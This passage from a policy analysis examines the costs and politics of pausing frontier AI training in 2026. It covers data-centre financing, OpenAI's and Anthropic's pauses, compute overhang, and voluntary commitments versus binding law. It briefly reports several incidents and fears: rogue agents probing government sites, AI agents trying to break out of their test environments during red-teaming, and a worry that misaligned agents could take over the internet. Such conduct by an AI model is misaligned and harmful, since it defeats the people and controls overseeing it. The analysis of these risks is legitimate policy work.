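How likely that is depends on who holds the debt, which is hard to find out. 许 reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that such structures have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt, of which banks hold about half. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to call this a risk to the whole financial system.

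### Tighter credit in autumn 2026

*Financing the AI boom* (2026), a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judged the risks to financial stability moderate. The Bank of England expressed more concern in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank thinks these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. A long halt would probably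 lower those expectations, but so would disappointing sales.

Lenders had already become more cautious. In October, *Wall Street hits its limit on debt-fueled AI spending* (Mills, 2026) reported that financiers had begun to doubt openly whether the spending could pay off. Worldwide issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Sources told Reuters that some banks hesitated to finance new projects even when companies such as Google or Anthropic backed them (*Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff*, 2026). Since January, investors had also raised the extra interest they demand on ten-year hyperscaler bonds by about half a percentage point, compared with a fifth of a point for strong industrial companies.

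Companies could still borrow, but at a higher price. The cloud company Nebius dropped a planned bond sale in October but obtained a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup the same month. Reuters also cites a Goldman Sachs projection that hyperscalers will issue over 60% more debt in 2027 than in 2026.

Expensive credit affects the cost of a later halt in two ways. Developers that can't borrow cheaply build less, so a halt would strand fewer assets. But companies that have already borrowed are less able to absorb a loss, so more of them might default. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, suggests that a coordinated slowdown would ease the financial pressure on AI developers that struggle to pay for both research and growing demand, but adds that public evidence doesn't show this to be the motive behind recent calls to slow down.

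### What an idle campus costs

A rough calculation gives the cost of leaving a one-gigawatt campus unused. Two-thirds of $41 billion is about $27.3 billion of equipment. If the owner writes this off evenly over five years, each idle month costs

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3} \times \$41\ \text{billion}}{60} \approx \$0.46\ \text{billion}$$

before interest. The owner has already paid for the equipment, so the write-off itself is only bookkeeping. It stands in for what the chips would have earned that month after running costs. An owner that expected just to break even would also have needed to earn its interest. At the 6.58% that Beignet pays, interest on the full $41 billion is another $0.22 billion a month, for a total of about $0.68 billion.

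Writing chips off evenly probably understates the loss for a new campus and overstates it for an old one, because chips earn most before better ones arrive. An alternative is to assume that their earning power falls by 30% a year, with the same total earnings over five years. The table shows the monthly cost under this and other assumptions, again before interest.

| Assumption | Cost per gigawatt per month |
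|---|---|
| Even write-off over five years | $0.46 billion |
| Even write-off over three years | $0.76 billion |
| Earning power falls 30% a year, campus in its first year | $0.82 billion |
| Earning power falls 30% a year, campus in its fifth year | $0.20 billion |
| Even write-off over five years, but half the chips were already serving customers, and the rest recover three-quarters of their value by doing the same | $0.06 billion |

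The last row matters most for a training pause, which needn't leave a campus idle, because chips that train models can generally also run them for customers. There was plainly demand for this in September 2026, when OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI had also paused some training runs by then. A company that is short of capacity can earn money with almost any chips it frees.

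Distance might prevent some of this reuse. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that developers can build training centres far from users, but serving customers often requires a quick response. A few hundredths of a second of extra delay makes little difference, though, when a model spends several minutes on a programming task.

A more serious doubt is whether there would be enough demand if every developer paused at once. They would all be offering their spare capacity, so the price of using a model would fall, which would benefit customers at the chip owners' expense. The shortage at OpenAI also followed the release of a popular new model, and developers would have no such releases to attract customers during a long pause. The three-quarters in the table is therefore more plausible for a short pause by one developer than for a long pause by all of them.

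### Sunk costs, avoidable losses and political weight

The money spent on a finished campus is a sunk cost, but a halt would still cost its owner future earnings. The owner of a half-built campus can also avoid the remaining construction costs by abandoning it. Suppose the owner has spent $20 billion and needs another $21 billion to finish a campus that would be worth $50 billion without a halt. Finishing would then gain the owner $29 billion. If a halt reduced the campus's value to $30 billion, the owner should still finish it but would gain only $9 billion, so the halt would cost $20 billion. If the value fell to $15 billion, the owner should abandon the site, and the halt would cost $29 billion. The $20 billion already spent doesn't affect either calculation, and it equals the loss in the first case only by coincidence.

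Politicians may weigh these costs differently. People who have invested in a campus will oppose a halt even if economists consider their money sunk, as power plant owners do when a government wants to close their plants early. Spreading the investment through leases and loans also gives more people a reason to object, though many of them, such as members of pension funds that own data-centre bonds, may not know they have a stake until it loses value.

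The effect on the wider economy also matters politically. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that the United States would basically be in recession without data centres. This probably overstates the long-run cost of a halt. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports don't add to GDP. Some of the workers and capital would also move elsewhere. The Bank of England thinks that AI investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world, in which case borrowing would get cheaper for other businesses if AI companies borrowed less. But these adjustments take time, and a government facing an election might care more about the job losses that come first.

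Political pressure can also favour a halt. After the US midterm elections in November 2026, Reuters reported that investors were worried about tighter oversight of data centres. Political pressure can therefore make a halt more or less likely, but a decision-maker should not count it as part of the economic loss.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

How much users would lose is harder to estimate because governments have rarely taken a widely used AI system away. In one brief case, Italy's data-protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April.

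Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in output in Italy after its ChatGPT ban with the change in other European countries over the same days. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Google searches and traffic data showed more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, such as the Tor network. They concluded that people quickly found ways around the ban but lost working time doing so.

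Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), makes the 50% figure less certain. Using daily data on more than 36,000 users, they found that the ban reduced experienced programmers' productivity on routine tasks, but that less experienced programmers produced more and better code in the short term. The second result is surprising if ChatGPT had been helping beginners, though they may have been wasting time on its mistakes. I give more weight to these mixed results than to the two-day fall.

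Investors reacted too. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares in Italian companies whose business was more exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less than shares in less exposed companies during the ban.

Four weeks without ChatGPT can't explain a 9% loss in value. A company valued at fifteen times its annual profit would lose only about 0.5% of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Investors may have expected a longer ban or stricter rules to follow, or something else may have affected the same companies. The 9% loss is therefore better evidence of investors' fears than of the ban's actual cost.

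All three studies cover a period of light use. ChatGPT was four months old, few companies had built it into their systems, and anyone could still reach it through a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Use is far heavier now. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, from September 2026, reported 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 100 million in 2023. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, a survey by the polling company Gallup from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it every day. The daily figure is the better guide to reliance, since someone who uses AI a few times a year can presumably manage without it.

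### Two withdrawals with substitutes available

OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with the new GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, and many users protested. Some had grown attached to the older model's manner, and others had adapted their work to it. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model again in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

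That share understates how many people relied on GPT-4o, because people on the free plan could no longer choose it by then. Even 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people. The episode also shows that a replacement can be better on most tests and still be worse for people who valued something the tests did not measure. Notice and a period of overlap gave these users time to adjust, which they didn't have the first time.

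A government can also order its agencies to stop using a supplier. In February 2026 President Trump told US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models immediately, but gave some, such as the Department of Defense, six months to do so. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked the order.

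The two deadlines give some indication of transfer costs. An official who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to another company's chatbot the same day. A military system with a model built into it needs new software, new security approval and fresh tests, and its operators need retraining. Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Department of Defense was worth up to $200 million, but that was the maximum price of the service. The cost of replacing it is hard to establish because it falls on many agencies and contractors, largely as staff time. The six-month deadline was also a political choice based on how long the government was willing to wait, and some systems may have needed longer.

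### Pausing training and withdrawing models

A training pause leaves existing models in place, so users lose only the improvements they would have received, whereas withdrawing a model takes away something they already use. Suppose a model is worth 10 units a month to a user, its next version would be worth 12, a rival's next version would be worth 11, and working without AI is worth 4.

| Change | What the user has next | Loss per month |
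|---|---|---|
| All developers pause training | The current model, worth 10 | 2 |
| One developer's models are withdrawn | The rival's next version, worth 11 | 1, plus the cost of moving |
| All models are withdrawn | Work without AI, worth 4 | 8, plus the cost of moving |

The government's order against Anthropic and OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o both resemble the middle row, because users could turn to another model. The Italian ban also resembles it in practice, because many people kept using ChatGPT itself. None of these cases shows what would happen if every comparable model disappeared, and multiplying their costs by today's number of users would probably underestimate the cost of losing them all.

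The loss from a pause starts small and grows as users miss out on more improvements. The loss from a withdrawal is largest at the start, when people have no other way to do the work, and falls as they find one. How far it falls depends partly on whether they have kept the skills and staff they had before adopting AI.

The difference is larger still for the owners of data centres. During a training pause, they can use their chips to serve customers, and the revenue helps pay the rent and loans. If a government withdrew all the models, the owners would have no customers to serve, and the cost per gigawatt would be much closer to $0.46 billion a month than to $0.06 billion.

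## Moving from continued development to a pause

How hard it is to pause training depends largely on who stops. One company can halt a training run within hours, but a halt by many countries would need an agreement, inspectors and a rule for starting again.

### Four ways to stop

| Who stops | Who pays | What someone has to verify | How development restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Its owners and investors, while rivals gain customers | Only its own compliance, unless it wants others to believe it | When its managers decide, with rivals' progress pressing them |
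| Several developers | All of them, and customers who wait longer for better models | That no member trains in secret | On an agreed date or after an agreed test |
| One state | Developers on its territory, their lenders and customers, while foreign developers gain | Every large computing site in the country | When a regulator or a new law lifts the order |
| Many states | Developers and customers in all of them, and taxpayers who fund inspections | Sites in other countries, including secret and military ones | By joint decision, or when a state withdraws |

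A developer can pause alone without anyone's consent, but it can't pause for long if others continue. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026 and argued against one developer pausing while others continue.

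An agreement among developers would ease that problem. Siddiqui reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September 2026. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The first developer to leave the agreement would also gain an advantage, because the others would have made no progress in the meantime.

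A state can order everyone on its territory to stop developing AI, and US lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. President Trump has ruled out "putting on brakes", but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in the same week he agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on AI dangers. Sharing information is a much smaller step than letting another country's inspectors into a data centre.

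### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The pause covered its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI stressed that it had not stopped all research, training or products.

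OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also explains how work restarted. Engineers moved research jobs to more secure systems one at a time, starting with safety research, and many jobs stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI gave no date for the largest planned run, which was to wait until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

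The effect on releases was small, a delay of about a month at most. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra, its next model, might be able to carry out highly dangerous cyberattacks. Its own safety policy required it to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, as Fortune reported in July. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and described stronger safeguards. OpenAI itself decided when it had met the policy's conditions, and Fortune reported that it began releasing the model within days.

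OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored, and said it would not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That 20% is a running cost of the safer method, while the transfer cost is the engineering needed to convert existing systems, plus the research delayed by that work.

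The second pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Staff also had to stop using its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* lists this use among the things that resumed. OpenAI had said that it would restart only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own test environments, then fixed the flaws they found. Frontier training has since run without internet access.

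OpenAI's leaders later wrote that this pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Idle equipment was probably a small part of that cost. On the assumptions used earlier for a one-gigawatt campus, eleven completely idle days cost about $170 million, and OpenAI was short of chips to serve customers, so it could have used idle ones for that. Lost research time may have mattered more, but outsiders can't estimate its effect.

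Outsiders also learned about the pauses late. OpenAI announced the August pause largely in the past tense. Condon's report on the second pause appeared six days after it began. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had agreed to stop for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on its announcements, would have waited three weeks too long to resume.

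### What Anthropic did

In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, adds that the company had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped after incidents involving their own models, so their pauses are weak evidence that one developer will stop because another does.

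In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. Unlike the company's previous delay, this one did not follow an incident. Amodei called it very substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

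Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). But Amodei's essay had also proposed legal limits on all frontier developers, and investors may have welcomed rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

### How an overhang builds up

A pause stops training runs, but chip production and research may continue. The unused chips and ideas that accumulate are called an overhang, and they allow AI capabilities to advance rapidly when the pause ends.

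Suppose a pause lasts a year and suppliers keep delivering, so that a developer ends it with three times as much usable computing power. Suppose researchers have also learned to get the same result from a third of the computation. The developer's first run after the pause can then use 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute of its last run before the pause. Effective compute is the amount of computation that the old methods would have needed for the same result.

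For a pause of $T$ years, the multiple is

$$(c \times a)^T$$

where $c$ is the yearly growth in usable computing power and $a$ is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. With both at 3, six months gives a threefold jump and two years an 81-fold one. Six weeks gives 29% and eleven days only 7%, so the pauses of 2026 were too short to build up much of an overhang.

Without a pause, the developer would have reached the same ninefold increase in smaller steps. With a new run every four months, each run would have been about 2.1 times as large as the last. The pause removes the models in between, in which testers might have found a new fault while it was still fairly harmless.

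The jump is smaller if the pause also covers chips or research. The best available figure for current hardware growth is Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. Computing power probably grows faster, because each dollar buys more of it over time. Efficiency is harder to measure, and Amodei believes AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026, so older estimates may be too low. The table therefore uses a low and a high value.

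| What continues during a one-year pause | Both grow 3-fold | Computing power 3.5-fold, efficiency 2-fold | Computing power 3.5-fold, efficiency 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip deliveries and research | 9 | 7 | 17.5 |
| Research only | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Chip deliveries only | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a complete stop to chip deliveries would not strictly limit the size of the first training run afterward. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A developer that raised that share to three-tenths could triple the size of its next run without new chips. Research is also harder to stop than chip production, because a small team with modest equipment can keep looking for better methods and leave few traces.

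However, a long pause would probably slow chip deliveries by itself. Developers order chips because they expect to sell better models, and lenders who were already wary in autumn 2026 would finance fewer data centres if nobody could say when training would resume. The ninefold figure is based on suppliers and lenders behaving as if there were no pause.

An agreement could also limit the jump directly, for example by allowing each new run at most twice the effective compute of the last and requiring tests between runs. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute normally doubles about every 3.8 months. If developers doubled it every 1.9 months after a one-year pause, they would need another year to reach where they would have been without the pause, because new chips and ideas would keep arriving. Each developer would be tempted to skip a step, so the inspectors would have to stay after the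 pause ended.

All this applies when the leading developers pause together. If only one of them stops, its rivals train the intermediate models in the meantime, and its large first run after the pause mostly brings it level with them.

### From the 2023 letter to shared limits

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter proposed that developers use the time to agree on safety protocols that independent experts would audit, and that governments impose a moratorium if developers refused to pause. No leading developer agreed to the pause.

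In the July 2026 staff letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. Nolan reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. A company that supports such a mechanism gives up little until someone uses it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

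Amodei's September essay sets out three steps towards pacing AI development, which he distinguishes from halting it. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Evaluator access comes first because nobody can rely on a limit without some way to check it.

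On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which a Dutch planner would recognise as a signpost. The plan has no trigger yet. As Constantin notes, it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

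### A full halt or no slowdown

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. He writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects safe superintelligence to take many more years of work. The pause would allow more time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, US developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing the race. Lifland's plan is a pathway in the Dutch sense because it includes this condition for changing course.

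Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he doesn't say what evidence would change its mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The complaint matters because Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. If one or two extra years are enough, as Amodei suggests, the United States' lead over China might cover most of that time. If the research takes many years, only an international agreement can provide them.

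Trump objects that the United States is "leading China by a lot" and that people who want to slow it down would throw the lead away. But a large lead would make a short pause safer. Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, which is ample for a six-week pause but not for one of several years. The objection is therefore strong against a long halt by one country but weak against the pauses that developers have tried so far. It applies to a halt that China joins only if China cheats.

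Others object that a pause delays the benefits of AI. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People who die during a pause can't benefit from a cure that arrives after it, so this loss is as irreversible as many of the harms the pause is meant to prevent. The number of people affected depends on how much the pause delays the cure. With an overhang, that delay can be much shorter than the pause itself. In the model described earlier, a one-year pause delayed completion by only two months. But the pause then also gives less extra time to improve safety at high levels of capability.

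### Whether 2023 was too early

Amodei now wants to slow down but thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because developers could not have used the extra time to learn how to solve the safety problems of later models. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them for this purpose would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology.

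The September pause partly supports Amodei. OpenAI used AI agents to find unknown flaws in its own defences within eleven days, which the models of 2023 could not have done. But many other measures that developers took in 2026 did not depend on advanced models, such as cutting off internet access, isolating risky work, inviting outside evaluators and starting to write down what evidence a training run should require. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still offered "initial guidelines" for such evidence in September 2026. The 2023 letter had called for shared protocols and outside audits, so it did answer Amodei's question about what to do during a pause.

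Developers could have done all this without pausing, but mostly didn't. A pause might have forced them to, or they might have spent the six months preparing larger training runs. Amodei's argument is convincing for experiments on how models misbehave, but much less so for building institutions, which takes years and is easier to do before an emergency.

The opposing case is that stopping has become more expensive since 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending roughly ninety times as much per month on computing as in 2023. If the cost of a pause had risen in proportion, waiting to pause would have been worthwhile only if a month of safety research were now ninety times as valuable as it was then. This overstates the increase for a short pause, because revenue has also grown and chips no longer used for training can serve customers. It is more accurate for a pause of several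 years, when the company would have to meet its purchase commitments without revenue from a new model.

Competition has probably made switching to a pause harder too. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult, partly because building it gets cheaper every year and more organisations are trying. They were arguing against stopping, but both trends also mean that a later stop has to cover more developers.

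Developers have become less opposed to a pause. In 2023 the leading developers rejected a six-month pause, but in 2026 two of them paused voluntarily and asked for shared limits. The incidents of that summer persuaded them more than three years of argument had, which fits Collingridge's view that a technology's harms are hard to foresee before it is widely used.

Amodei's reasoning about 2023 could also justify waiting in 2026, because next year's models will be even better subjects for research. He argues for acting now because the danger is growing faster than before. He fears that within six to twelve months a group of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet. If he is right, a developer that waited another year for more informative models would be studying models that could already do this.

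## Moving from voluntary commitments to binding law

Most of the limits AI developers have accepted so far are promises. To make them binding, a government has to pass a law, set up a body to enforce it and decide which existing rules it replaces. Earlier promises can make this easier by leaving behind tested standards, trained auditors and companies that want their rivals to follow the same rules. They can also make it harder, by leading legislators to think no law is necessary or by giving them a template that suits the companies that wrote it.

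### How promises help or delay a law

Suppose a developer spends 20 units a year on outside audits and its rival spends nothing. A law requiring both to spend 20 units would cost the first developer nothing extra and remove its rival's advantage, so the first developer has a reason to support it. If the law required 50 units, that reason would be much weaker. A company may therefore campaign for a law that matches its own practice and against any stronger one.

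Good safety practices can also spread without a law, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect but thinks that Anthropic's standard is still far too low and that the company speeds up AI development by staying in front.

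Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled the opposite effect in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily, and citizens then decide whether to organise a campaign for a law. The companies do just enough that a campaign isn't worth the trouble. Economists call this pre-emption, although in US law the word means that federal law overrides state law.

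For example, suppose a law would bring 10 units of safety, and a campaign for it would cost citizens 4 units and succeed with probability $p$. If companies already provide $s$ units voluntarily, the campaign is worthwhile only if

$$p\,(10 - s) > 4$$

| Chance that the campaign succeeds | Voluntary safety needed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 40% or less | 0 |

Companies therefore promise more when a law is more likely. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in American data. Between 1988 and 1992, toxic emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups.

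In the model, citizens lose nothing when companies prevent a law in this way. A campaign that is certain to succeed would give them 10 units of safety at a cost of 4, and voluntary safety gives them the same net 6 units without a campaign. This holds only if companies keep their promise. Suppose they later cut voluntary safety from 6 units to 3, and a new campaign would cost 8 units because the old one has dispersed. The new campaign would gain only 7 units, less than its cost, so nobody starts it and citizens are left with 3. The extra 4 units that a campaign now costs are a transfer cost.

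Governments can weaken their own position too. In a later model of government-sponsored voluntary programmes, Lyon and Maxwell (2003) found that companies may fight a tax harder if they expect a softer programme when the tax fails.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association later started Responsible Care, which required its members to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties.

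*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, worked. It followed 3,606 American chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996 and compared each one's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and type. Members included a disproportionate number of heavy polluters, and members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data up to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

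Non-members may have copied some of the codes, in which case both studies would understate the programme's benefits. But the results are hard to explain if membership led to large improvements. The most likely explanation is that companies could benefit from the programme's good reputation without following its codes. Researchers could assess the voluntary programme only because a 1986 law required plants to report their toxic emissions.

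### From the 2023 commitments to state laws

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. Nine more companies joined later. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Their Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. For model weight security, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Some of these companies may have protected their weights without disclosing how, but outsiders could not tell whether they had kept the promise.

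At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each said it would define the risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep those risks below the limits it had set.

California turned part of this promise into law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must now publish a safety framework, comply with it and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, partly because it matched what leading developers already did. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its July 2026 rate.

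New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027.

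The voluntary commitments that companies made in 2024 probably helped California legislate, since the frameworks they promised became a legal duty within twenty months. But the companies still decide how much risk those frameworks allow, and New York then weakened its own bill to match California's law.

### Promises under competition

Companies have changed their promises when they feared falling behind. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic revised its own policy in February 2026, withdrawing its promise to pause and separating the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

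The list of industry-wide measures is useful to legislators because it shows which rules the company says it would accept if its rivals had to follow them too. But a government that had relied on the company's original promise would have lost that protection just as competition intensified.

SB 53 makes it harder for a developer to break a promise secretly, but it wouldn't have prevented the change. A developer has to follow its framework, but it can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

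### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that the title refers to AI in general, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for it.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and should prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an external auditor should check them independently. Finally, an independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

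The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that fall short. But Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, wrote that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the pact. Trump also considered a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

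The text leaves open whether the measures should become law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making them law, but the administration has published no plan or date. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president had praised cooperation with AI companies as an alternative to regulating them. The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

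A government task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed on the first deadlines with the companies in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will only "aim" to hold the first board review by then, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

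The Accord is stricter than Responsible Care was in its early years because it requires an outside auditor, but it has the same weakness, since a company can ignore the auditor's findings without a penalty. A separate federal programme is harder to judge because the administration kept its framework for testing frontier models secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The administration completed the voluntary framework in August, under an order that asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

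Voluntary commitments can have legal consequences even when no law requires them. After Democrats won majorities in Congress in November, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making such commitments, and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. These consequences give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less as a law becomes more likely, whereas Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts that they will promise more.

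### The proposals in Congress

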